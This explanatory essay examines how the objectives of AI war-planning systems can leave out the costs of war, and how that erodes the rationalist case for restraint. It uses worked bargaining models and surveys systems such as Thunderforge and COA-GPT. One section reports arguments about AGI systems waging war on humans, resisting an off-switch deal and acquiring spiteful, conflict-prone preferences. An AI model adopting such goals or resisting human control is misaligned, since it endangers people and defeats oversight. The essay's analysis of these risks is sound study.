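# Costs left out of the objectives of AI war planners

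## What does an AI war planner optimise, and which costs can it leave out?

An AI war planner is an AI system that generates, compares or recommends military plans, from a single operation to a whole campaign. To recommend one plan over another, it needs a measure of how good a plan is, which somebody has to supply. Political scientists have long argued that the costs of war give a rational decision-maker a reason to settle rather than fight. This argument applies to an AI system only if its measure includes those costs. A planner that scores plans only by the chance of taking a city will rank a ruinous plan above a much less destructive one whenever the ruinous plan is slightly more likely to work.

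The planner's *objective* is the reward function, list of evaluation criteria or written instruction used to score plans. *Mission success* means achieving the stated military aim, regardless of the harm or losses involved. A *cost term* is a part of the objective that lowers a plan's score as a given harm or loss grows. A *constraint* is a limit that a plan may not cross, and it does not lower the score of a plan that stays within it.

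### What current planners do

Military headquarters compared options when planning long before AI. Staff officers gather information, draft several plans, called courses of action, and test them against likely enemy moves before a commander chooses one. AI systems now do parts of this work. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration by the software company Palantir in which an analyst asks a chatbot how to respond to an enemy unit. The chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and the analyst can send the options to a commander for approval.

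Thunderforge is a more ambitious system, intended to help plan campaigns, test battle scenarios and anticipate threats. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reported that the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build it in March 2025. Scale AI's white paper, *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), describes how it works. A staff officer types a request in ordinary language. AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software, set up and start runs in military simulators, including SAFE-SiM, which models combat from the seafloor to space. Other agents read the results, write reports and launch further runs with changed variables, through thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations. The staff then pick from the resulting plans. By October 2026 the American commands for the Pacific and Europe were using the system, according to *Media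 Monitor* (2026), a digest of an item in the trade outlet Breaking Defense. Planning teams in an independent test finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups.

Scale AI has published no scoring formula for Thunderforge, but the white paper says planners should be able to find the courses of action with "the highest likelihood of mission success", and that simulations of this kind serve to "maximize the probability of victory". Both phrases define the aim as a chance of winning, without mentioning costs. SAFE-SiM can account for some costs by analysing trade-offs in logistics and force structure. Others are treated as constraints on plans rather than as part of the objective. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), the company's summary of the paper, promises testing to ensure that agents respect rules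 of engagement and "policy envelopes". These sources are sales literature, and a classified system may count more costs than they list.

Other American programmes disclose about as little. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's launch statement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, mentions legal and ethical obligations and the reduction of "collateral risk", but does not explain how options are ranked.

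*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 Air Force trial at Nellis Air Force Base that rated plans on whether they were "viable", meaning roughly that they could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. An AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of its solutions viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. The vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks. A plan can also pass this test even if its losses would be ten times what its aim is worth. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Colonel John Ohlund says he hopes that machine-made courses of action will also show "risk, opportunity gain/loss, material gain/loss".

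### Rewards, weights and instructions

A reward function is a rule that scores what happens in a simulated battle. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, shifting it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. A cost enters the function as a penalty. In *COA-GPT*, a US Army research planner, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) deduct ten points for each friendly unit lost. The start-up Smack Technologies also uses reinforcement learning to build its planner. Its chief executive, Andy Markoff, says in Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance* that military experts review simulated wars frame by frame and correct anything that would never happen. The company works with the Marine Corps on plans one to three months ahead, and Markoff says the models' single purpose is to deter and, if required, win a third world war. Smack has not disclosed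 its reward function, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lost aircrew or a dead civilian lowers the score.

Weighted criteria are closer to what human staffs do on paper. Evaluators rate each course of action on several scales, multiply each rating by a weight and add up. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, use a compact version for a benchmark of 50 synthetic scenarios:

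score = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

The weights determine how much extra cost a gain in effectiveness can offset. A gain of 0.3 in effectiveness adds 0.15 to the score, which offsets a rise of 0.5 in cost. Because cost enters as one number, somebody has to decide beforehand what goes into it, and a harm left out at that stage has no effect on the score, however heavily cost is weighted. Vidra and colleagues name a badly specified metric as the main threat to the validity of their own results.

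A language model can also plan from a written instruction instead of a formula. The instruction for COA-GPT's test battle is to move forces across a river, destroy all hostile forces and seize a point on the map. The prompt also asks the model to explain why each plan is acceptable, meaning that the plan must "balance cost and risk with advantage gained". The prompt doesn't specify which costs to count or how much advantage would justify them, so the weights depend on tendencies that the model acquired in training. Larger exercises also use written instructions. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that staff at a US Space Command summit in November 2025 used AI tools to help develop a campaign order from five written objectives, command guidance and doctrine. Such instructions are hard to word well. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army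 data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT's programme manager, Amar Marathe, calls communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle.

An AI war planner can combine these forms of objective. Thunderforge uses a written request together with simulators that have their own numerical measures, and a cost can be left out of either the request or the measures.

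### Five costs

*Own casualties* are the dead and wounded of the planner's own side. Service members and their families bear them, mostly within hours or days of the fighting, though care for the disabled continues for decades. They are the easiest cost to measure in advance because a combat simulator has to track friendly units anyway. But units are only a rough stand-in for people, since a count of lost tanks is the same whether or not the crews escape.

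*Civilian harm* covers death, injury, displacement and the loss of homes, water or hospitals among people who live where the war happens but are not fighting in it. Bombing can kill people immediately, and it can also cause deaths over the following months, for example by destroying a water plant. Planners can estimate direct deaths from population density and weapon effects. Indirect deaths are harder to estimate because they can be measured only as a difference from normal mortality.

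*Economic damage* falls on taxpayers, firms and trading partners, often far from the fighting. Military spending is due immediately, while debt, reconstruction and lost trade add up over years. This damage can be measured in money, though any figure for lost output depends on a guess about how the economy would have done in peace. Losses of munitions and equipment also count as economic damage once somebody prices their replacement, and planning software seems most likely to track these losses.

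*Domestic political costs*, such as lost votes, lost seats and a legislature that stops cooperating, fall on the government that chose the war. They can appear in opinion polls within weeks or only at the next election. In September 2026 the host of ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* remarked that the Iran war was apparently about to give the president's opponents three Senate seats. That was a commentator's guess before the vote, but it illustrates how politicians might count these costs in seats. Lost seats matter because they are one way for the people who bear a war's costs to impose some on the leader who chose it, though they are not in themselves a loss to the country.

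*Reputational costs* are losses of trust and goodwill abroad. They fall on the state as a whole, including later governments that had no part in the war. They take effect when an ally refuses the use of its bases or a rival disbelieves a promise, which may happen years later or never. Surveys of foreign opinion, votes in international bodies and allies' decisions on basing give some indication of these costs, but none is easy to convert into points on a planner's scale.

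The costs overlap, and harm to foreign civilians can fall under several at once. Losing a soldier directly weakens the planner's own force, whereas a foreign civilian's death takes nothing from the state's army or treasury and is a cost to that state only through its values, its law or other people's reactions. The state's citizens may care about the death for its own sake. Its law may forbid or limit the harm. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* lists proportional use of force and the immunity of noncombatants among the core principles of the laws of war, and NATO's planning doctrine includes the alliance's policy on protecting civilians among its references. Voters, allies and the survivors may also respond in ways that hurt the state later.

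This concerns how a state counts harm, and doesn't lessen the harm to those who suffer it. In practice, a simulator that models two armies and their supplies will produce figures for friendly losses by default, but none for civilian losses unless somebody adds civilians to the model and a cost term for them to the objective.

### Four faults in one plan

An AI war planner may recommend a needlessly bloody plan for any of four reasons. Its objective may *omit* a real cost, giving it zero weight. The objective may *underweight* the cost, giving it less weight than the state would endorse on reflection. It may treat the cost only as a constraint. Or the objective may weight the cost properly, but the planner may forecast it wrongly.

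Suppose that a state wants to seize a port and that its planner compares two courses of action, both invented here. A direct assault has a 90 per cent chance of success and would kill 400 civilians. An encirclement has a 70 per cent chance and would kill 50. Holding the port is worth 100 points to the state, and all other costs come to 20 points under either plan. On reflection the state would give up one point to prevent ten civilian deaths, a weight of 0.1 per death. Its proper objective is therefore:

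score = 100 × chance of success − 20 − 0.1 × civilian deaths

The assault scores 90 − 20 − 40 = 30 and the encirclement scores 70 − 20 − 5 = 45. Each fault reverses this order, so that the assault scores higher.

| How the planner handles civilian deaths | Assault | Encirclement | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper weight, accurate forecast | 30 | 45 | Encirclement |
| Omitted (weight 0) | 70 | 50 | Assault |
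| Underweighted (weight 0.02) | 62 | 49 | Assault |
| Constraint only (at most 500 deaths) | 70 | 50 | Assault |
| Proper weight, but a forecast of 100 deaths for the assault | 60 | 45 | Assault |

Giving civilian deaths too little weight does not always change the recommendation. The assault's better odds are worth 20 points and the encirclement spares 350 lives, so the assault ranks higher only if the weight falls below 20/350, or about 0.057 points per death. At a weight of 0.08, the state would undervalue civilians by a fifth but still get the right plan, the encirclement.

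If the limit is 500 deaths and the objective has no cost term, the planner gives no weight to deaths below the limit. If heavier bombardment raised the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent and the deaths from 400 to 490, the planner would add the bombardment to gain one point. Under the proper objective, the change loses eight points. A limit of 300 would have ruled out the assault and produced the right choice, so a constraint can work when it is set at the right level. Constraints also suit acts that a state would not commit for any advantage. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, warns that rewarding only enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating old fallacies of attrition, and it calls for testing models against strict legal and ethical constraints. Such tests would catch unlawful plans but would not distinguish between two lawful plans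 that differ by hundreds of deaths. The legal rule of proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, and a fixed limit leaves out that comparison.

The bad forecast needs a different repair, which is better information about the town. Perhaps the planner assumed that most residents had already fled. Correcting that fixes the ranking at once. Fixing the ranking through the objective would require a weight above 0.4 per death, four times the weight the state believes is right, and would distort every other plan.

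Most of these faults can be distinguished by adding 50 civilian deaths to the planner's forecast for the assault and running the comparison again. If the planner omits the cost, the score stays at 70. If it underweights the cost, the score falls from 62 to 61. Under the constraint, the score also stays at 70, but the assault is removed from the list once further additions bring the deaths above 500. If the fault is a bad forecast, the score drops by five points, as it should, so the test doesn't detect the error. Only comparing the planner's earlier forecasts with what happened would reveal it.

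## Why do the costs of war give a rational planner a reason for restraint?

The costs of war bear on whether the state should fight for the port at all, as well as on whether it should assault or encircle it. Fighting destroys lives and property that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division that the war would have produced. This is the *restraint argument*: a rational planner avoids war or escalation because a less destructive settlement exists.

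Fearon (1995), a political scientist, gave the argument its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Many scholars at the time thought that war needed little further explanation if both sides expected to gain more than they lost. Fearon objected that even a profitable war is wasteful, because the two sides could have reached the same outcome without the deaths and debt, and they know this before the war starts. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from settling. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), this view of war as a failure of bargaining has since displaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

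### The bargaining range

Suppose that sides A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and let x stand for A's share, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the shares. For a side that judges a gamble by its average result, war is worth:

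A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

B: (1 − p) − cB

A does better with any settlement that gives it more than p − cA. B keeps 1 − x under a settlement, and does better whenever 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer every settlement in this interval to fighting:

p − cA < x < p + cB

The interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war to the two sides.

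Fearon illustrates the range with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither should accept less than $30. In whole dollars, every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting would.

A stronger side can demand more. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth $70 to A and −$10 to B, and B would be better off handing over the entire $100 than fighting. This kind of restraint has little to do with fairness, and a planner that follows the argument may still advise its government to make threats and extract concessions. Lake and Wan explain that power affects which side gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

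The term cA measures A's costs relative to what A stands to win. If a war costs A $20 and the prize is worth $100 to A, cA is 0.2. If A valued the same prize at $200, cA would fall to 0.1, so doubling the value of victory has the same effect as halving every cost. This can mislead a planner. In the earlier port example, if the objective gave the port 200 points instead of the 100 it is worth, the assault would score 180 − 20 − 40 = 120 and the encirclement 140 − 20 − 5 = 115. The planner would recommend the assault even though it counted every civilian death at the proper weight.

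A military planner is more likely to supply estimates for a bargain than to negotiate it. Staff officers or software estimate the chance of victory and the likely losses, and political leaders decide what to demand and concede. But a government that receives a good estimate of its chance of victory, p, and a poor one of its cost of war, cA, will misjudge the least it should accept.

### What the model assumes

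The result depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, neither side has a taste for risk, and the sides can divide whatever they are disputing.

The sides may disagree about the probability of victory. If each felt certain of winning in the $100 example, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders know only one probability can be correct, so they should realise that some acceptable settlement exists, even if they cannot tell where it lies.

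Attitudes to risk can widen or close the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A risk-neutral side is indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100, while a risk-averse side prefers the sure $50. Fearon notes that risk aversion alone keeps a range open, even if leaders bear no costs for war. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, and each would accept a sure $25 in place of an even chance of the whole amount. Both would prefer any split between $25 and $75 to a war without costs.

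So risk aversion could restrain even a planner with no cost terms, but probably not many planners are risk-averse. A planner is risk-neutral if it ranks plans by their average score and the score rises in proportion to what the state wins. A risk-seeking planner would be worse. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets that can be expected to end in the loss of the state and the regime. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception.

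The assumption that the disputed good can be divided looks like the weakest, since some goods, such as a throne, cannot be. Fearon replies that governments can usually add money to a deal or link it to another dispute. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also allocate goods by lottery, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. When governments cannot reach such a compromise, the obstacle is often domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have taken turns, but no public would have accepted it.

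### How rational sides can still end up fighting

Rational sides might fail to reach a deal even when a bargaining range exists. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The sides may have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

When a state does not know what war would cost its opponent, it may do better on average by making a demand that risks war. Suppose that A and B are bargaining over $100 and each has an even chance of winning a war. A does not know B's cost of fighting, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. If A demands $50, B always gives in. If A demands $60, B fights whenever its cost is below $10, which happens a quarter of the time. If war costs A $20, the higher demand brings A 0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $30 = $52.50 on average, so A takes the risk. If war cost A $40, the same demand would bring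 only 0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $10 = $47.50, and A would demand the safe $50. The numbers are invented, but the example follows Fearon's model, in which A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own costs are small enough.

B could announce how willing it is to fight, but a weak B has every reason to make the same announcement as a strong one. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Revealing its true strength can also put B at a disadvantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians without giving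 away how it meant to fight.

One hope for military AI is that better analysis might reduce such misjudgements. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that algorithms which reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence. In crisis games in 2023, the think tank gave 29 experienced national security professionals the same crisis, but told only some of them how advanced a rival's AI was. This information made no statistically significant difference to the players' first responses. The games were a narrower test, and did not show that AI gives governments a more accurate picture of each other.

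Inability to commit can cause war even if both sides know everything. Let pF be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and pS its chance if B does. A will keep to a settlement only if x is at least pF − cA, and B only if x is at most ps + cB. No stable settlement exists when:

pF − pS > cA + cB

In the $100 example, the costs add up to 0.4. If striking first raised A's chance of victory from 25 to 75 per cent, the advantage would be 0.5. This would exceed those costs, so each side would be tempted to attack despite any agreement. Fearon doubts that such pure cases are common, and thinks that first-strike advantages more often make other problems harder to solve by narrowing the bargaining range.

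Shifts in power cause a similar difficulty. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger. A declining state will therefore prefer to fight while it still has good odds if the expected decline is large enough relative to its costs of fighting. Some concessions themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

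Costs therefore restrain a rational side by creating a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and by discouraging greedy demands, first strikes and preventive wars.

### Leaders who enjoy the benefits and leave others to pay

All of this treats each state as a single actor that receives the gains and suffers the losses. Fearon explicitly sets aside explanations based on irrational leaders and those in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he considers the second kind "very important empirically." Much research has since taken it up. Lake and Wan describe newer work that keeps the bargaining framework but looks at the incentives of individual leaders, for whom a war can make sense even if its costs are too high for the state.

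An AI war planner's objective can award points for success but leave out the losses of the people who suffer in the war. The planner can then be rational by the standard of its objective and still recommend a war that its state should avoid. The economists Jackson and Morelli measure the equivalent gap in human leaders with a ratio they call political bias.

*The Puzzle of War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that indifference to citizens is not enough to make war rational, because an absolute ruler whose interests are the same as the state's would still prefer a settlement, if only one that enriched the ruler. This is right as long as war uses up something the ruler wants, such as money or soldiers. The argument is less reassuring for an AI war planner, which has no treasury of its own and has reason to avoid only the losses that its objective counts.

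### The restraint argument and AI agents

Most writers who apply the argument to AI are thinking of systems that pursue their own goals, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least broadly human abilities. Such a system would be a party to the dispute, whereas an AI war planner works for one of the parties. Both cases raise the same question of what the system counts as a cost.

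Some of these writers expect capable agents to settle rather than fight. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, argues that powerful AI systems could solve the problems that human diplomats have failed to solve. They could inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), jointly train a successor to enforce a treaty, and give it control of weapons. Incompatible goals would usually not prevent a deal, because rational agents would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight. In the $100 example, tossing a coin for the whole sum is worth $50 to each side, while fighting for it is worth $30.

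The lottery needs enforcement too, because the loser of the toss may decide to fight after all. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts that AI systems and humans could reach and keep such a bargain. Humans cannot easily translate an AI's benchmark scores into a chance of victory, so the two sides may disagree badly about the odds. AI abilities also grow quickly, sometimes in jumps, which makes promises about the future hard to believe. A deal that gave humans an off-switch would itself shift power, as the Finnish islands would have. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, similarly sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war between states before one of them develops superhuman AI.

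AI could also lower the costs of war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, another forum post, points out that an AGI would cost almost nothing to copy, and that governments might expect a war begun in cyberspace to stay there and kill fewer people. Lower costs would narrow the bargaining range, though the post concludes that AGI under its makers' control would not greatly increase the overall probability of conflict. Goldstein says a large gap in power has a similar effect and compares it to humans stepping on anthills.

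These objections mostly accept that war is costly to the agents involved. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series from the Center on Long-Term Risk, questions this as well. Clifton's post on the causes of conflict, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, points out that a conflict costly to humans may not be costly to the AI systems fighting it. If even one agent loses nothing by its own standards, there may be no settlement that every party prefers to fighting, however honest or trusting the parties are.

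Clifton describes several *conflict-prone preferences* that shrink the bargaining range. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept less than the settlement it wants. A risk-seeking agent accepts bad gambles. A spiteful agent values the other side's losses, which partly offset its own. If A valued each dollar B went without at 50 cents, the least A would accept in the $100 example would rise from $30 to about $43. If both sides valued the other's losses as highly as their own gains, the range would shrink to the even split.

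Clifton thinks extreme versions of these preferences are unlikely, and *Freeing Thucydides* describes agents that directly value each other's losses as fairly contrived. Training could still produce milder versions. An agent selected for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, has reason to give up some of its own score to lower theirs. An AI system that learns from human choices may also copy biases towards conflict that the humans would not endorse on reflection.

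Spite looks less contrived in a military planner, whose objective might award points for enemy casualties, a practice WARBENCH warns against. Such an objective values the other side's losses even when they don't bring the state closer to its aim. An objective that omits a cost can make war look less harmful than it is, even if it doesn't reward harm.

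## What happens to the restraint argument when the planner does not count its side's costs?

An omission in the objective does not make a war any cheaper. If state A follows its planner's advice, A still suffers the full cost of fighting, cA, but it bargains as if the cost were only the part that the planner counts. Call that part k. It is zero if the objective has no terms for A's own costs. A then turns down every settlement worth less than p − k, although it would gain from any settlement worth more than p − cA. The bargaining range that the two sides act on becomes:

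p − k < x < p + cB

Its width falls from cA + cB to k + cB.

Even if A's planner counts none of A's costs (k = 0), some range remains, because B will give something up to avoid its own costs. In the $100 example, the full range gave A between $30 and $70. If the planner ignores A's $20 cost, it values war at $50 instead of $30, so only the splits that give A between $50 and $70 remain. If it counts half the cost, A's minimum is $40.

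If B's planner omits B's costs as well, B also holds out for $50, and the even split is the only settlement left. Neither planner prefers it to war, since both score the two options equally. A small further fault, such as a point awarded for each enemy casualty, would then be enough to tip them into a war that wastes $40 of the $100. (Risk-averse planners would still prefer the even split.)

### Less room for error

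When both sides know everything and can keep a deal, one planner's omission of its side's costs narrows the range of deals both would accept but does not cause a war. The narrower range leaves less room for other mistakes, such as overconfidence. Suppose A and B are in dispute over $100, fighting would cost each of them $20, and each puts its own chance of winning at 65 per cent. If both count their costs, each expects $65 − $20 = $45 from fighting, and $100 is enough to satisfy them. If A's planner omits A's cost, A holds out for $65 while B still wants $45, and $100 cannot cover the total of $110.

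*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Rival states are therefore likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power, and such disagreements may become more common.

A better negotiating procedure cannot always make up for a smaller range of settlements that both sides would accept. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, models a leader who counts only a fraction of the war costs that citizens pay, and asks when a powerful mediator could rule out war. Each side knows its own strength, and a weak side can pretend to be strong, so the mediator has to offer terms that both sides would accept even if each were as strong as it could be. Such terms exist only if the values that the two sides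 would then place on going to war add up to no more than the value of what they are dividing.

Suppose in the $100 example that the strongest version of each side expects to win 65 per cent of the time. When both sides count their full costs, war is worth $45 to each. These values add up to $90, so the mediator can guarantee peace. If A's planner omits A's cost and A follows it completely, A's value for war rises to $65. The total is then $110, and no procedure can guarantee peace. Liu also includes citizens in the decision, weighted by their influence. If people who count the full cost had half the influence over A's decision, A's value for war would be $55, the average of $65 and $45. The total would then be exactly $100, just low enough for peace to be guaranteed.

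Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a lottery with the same odds as the war would be better for both sides, even if they have a taste for risk, because it avoids the costs of fighting. A planner that counts no costs scores the lottery and the war the same, so it has no reason to choose the lottery.

### Bigger demands and a greater risk of war

Leaving out A's own costs does more damage when A does not know what war would cost B. In Fearon's model of this situation, A makes one demand, x, and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.

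B keeps 1 − x if it accepts and expects 1 − p − cB if it fights, so it fights whenever its cost is below x − p. Let m stand for this margin, the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. The chance of war is then m/C. If B accepts, A gets p + m. If B fights, A's planner scores the result at p − k. The average score of a demand is:

(1 − m/C) × (p + m) + (m/C) × (p − k) = p + m − m(m + k)/C

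A larger margin brings A more if B gives in, but makes B more likely to fight. The score peaks where its slope, 1 − (2m + k)/C, reaches zero, which is at m = (C − k)/2. So:

best demand = p + (C − k)/2

chance of war = (C − k)/(2C)

If k is at least C, the planner demands only p and B never fights. Below that level, every reduction in the counted cost raises both the demand and the risk of war. In the earlier $100 example, a state that would lose $20 by fighting does best to demand $60, with a 25 per cent risk of war. A planner that left out the $20 would demand $70, and the risk would double to 50 per cent.

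In an invented example, a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning (p = 0.6) and a true cost of war of 0.30. Its rival's cost lies between 0 and 0.4.

| Cost that A's planner counts | Demand | Chance of war | Planner's score | A's true average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (0.30) | 0.65 | 12.5% | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Half (0.15) | 0.725 | 31.25% | 0.639 | 0.592 |
| None | 0.80 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.55 |

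A could have demanded 0.60 and received it for certain. If the planner counts the full cost, its gamble on a slightly larger demand is only slightly better than that safe demand. If it counts half the cost or none of it, A does worse on average than it would have with the safe demand. The planner that counts none of the cost gives its plan the highest score of the three, 0.70, even though that plan has the worst true result, so a government that chose between planners by these scores would pick the most harmful one.

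Compared with the best A could do, A loses (cA − k)²/(4C) on average, so the loss grows with the square of the cost its planner leaves out. Leaving out 0.03 of the 0.30 lowers A's average result by less than 0.001, because near the best demand the gain from asking for more nearly offsets the extra risk. Leaving out all 0.30 lowers it by about 0.056. In this example, A's average result falls below the safe result of 0.60 once its planner counts less than two-thirds of the true cost. The risk of war rises by 1.25 percentage points for every 0.01 of omitted cost, so a small omission can make war noticeably more likely even when it barely lowers A's average result.

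The figures depend on the assumption that B's cost is equally likely to take any value in its range. On that assumption, a planner that counts none of its side's costs runs a 50 per cent risk of war whatever the size of C, as long as its demand does not exceed the whole prize. Fearon proves more generally that, under many patterns of uncertainty, a lower cost to A never reduces its best demand. His model leaves out counter-offers, which might let the two sides recover from an excessive first demand.

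### Dropping one cost at a time

A real objective is more likely to leave out some costs than all of them. The table below splits the 0.30 among the five kinds of cost and shows what happens if the planner omits only one. The split is illustrative and not based on data. It includes domestic political costs because the government that makes the decision bears them.

| Omitted cost | Size | Chance of war | Increase, in percentage points |
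|---|---|---|---|
| Own casualties | 0.10 | 25% | 12.5 |
| Economic damage | 0.08 | 22.5% | 10 |
| Civilian harm | 0.05 | 18.75% | 6.25 |
| Domestic political costs | 0.04 | 17.5% | 5 |
| Reputational costs | 0.03 | 16.25% | 3.75 |

The increases add together, so all five omissions raise the risk from 12.5 per cent to 50 per cent. A's losses grow with the square of the total omission. If each of the five omissions were made in a different planner, they would lower A's average result by a total of about 0.013. All five in one planner lower it by 0.056, more than four times as much.

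A planner that counted only its own side's casualties would include 0.10 of the full cost of 0.30. It would demand 0.75 and run a 37.5 per cent risk of war, three times the risk it would run if it counted the full cost. A's true average result would be about 0.58. Counting the largest single cost therefore helps somewhat, but A would still do worse on average than it could have done without any risk.

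### Smaller shifts of power become reasons to attack

Costs also discourage a declining state from attacking before its rival grows stronger. Powell calculates how large the coming shift has to be before the declining state prefers to fight. In his version, two states divide a territory again and again, and a war would settle the matter permanently while destroying a fraction d of the territory's value. The rising state's chance of winning is about to increase, once, by an amount Δ. If the declining state cares about the future almost as much as the present, it will fight when:

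Δ × (1 − d) > d

The declining state has reason to attack when it would gain more by fighting now rather than later than the fighting would destroy. If war destroys 20 per cent of the territory's value, the shift in power has to exceed 25 percentage points. If both sides' planners count only half of that destruction, a shift of just over 11 points is enough. If they count none of it, any shift is enough.

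The effect is weaker when only one side omits the costs. If only the declining state's planner leaves out the destruction, the rising state still wants to avoid it and will settle for less than it could win with its new strength. With even odds at the start and 20 per cent destruction, Powell's set-up then gives a threshold of 12.5 points, half the original 25.

The size of the effect also depends on how long the costs last. In Fearon's version of preventive war, the cost falls once but the prize yields income every year forever, so even a large cost restrains a patient state very little. Suppose the declining state values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, and war would cost it two years' worth of the whole prize. Starting from even odds, it attacks if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise above roughly 58 per cent. If its planner leaves out the cost and the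 rival knows this, the threshold is 56 per cent. Leaving out the cost matters much more if war does lasting damage, as when it kills people or wrecks an economy for decades.

Powell shows that preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory share a mechanism. The sides fight when power would shift by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side takes what it could secure by fighting. Leaving out costs makes this surplus look smaller. In the $100 example, the two sides' combined costs of $40 outweigh a first-strike advantage of 25 percentage points, which is worth $25. If A's planner omits A's half of the costs, the remaining $20 is less than that advantage, and no settlement is stable.

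AI may itself cause the shifts in power that make these calculations urgent. Rendall and colleagues argue that very rapid progress could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals, or at least make them fear this. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superintelligent AI. They reply that unjustified worries about a first strike might still make states quick to attack in a crisis. A planner that omits its side's costs would more readily treat such a worry as a reason to strike.

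### Omitted costs and political bias

The closest human counterpart to an omitted cost is *political bias*. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli define it as a leader's share of the gains from war divided by their share of what is at risk. A king who would keep 30 per cent of any conquest but owns 10 per cent of his country's wealth has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country as a whole would. Bias can fall below 1, for example if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

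In their model, war destroys a share d of each country's wealth, whoever wins, and the winner also takes a share g of the loser's. If the other side offers no payment to prevent a war, A's leader attacks when:

bias × p × g × (B's wealth) > [d + (1 − p) × g] × (A's wealth)

The left side is the expected gain multiplied by the leader's bias. The right side is the expected loss, from certain destruction and possible defeat. In Jackson and Morelli's example, both countries have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, war destroys 10 per cent, and the winner takes 40 per cent. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 and the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.2) × 100 = 30, so a leader attacks only if his or her bias exceeds 1.5.

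An AI war planner receives no share of a war's gains or losses, but its objective can still weight gains more heavily than losses. Halving the weight on every loss has the same effect as a bias of 2. Leaving out only the destruction has a different effect, because the planner still counts what its state would lose in a defeat. In the example, the expected loss it counts falls from 30 to 20, which equals the expected gain, so the planner is indifferent between war and peace.

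Between these two equally wealthy countries, an unbiased leader who counts everything would attack only with a better than 62.5 per cent chance of winning. A planner that omits only the destruction would need better than 50 per cent. A leader with a bias of 3, who also discounts the losses of defeat, would attack with a chance of just over 31 per cent. An objective that omits casualties and damage should therefore not lead a state into wars it will probably lose, at least against an equal, as long as it still penalises defeat. If it rewards victory without penalising defeat, it could lead the state into such wars.

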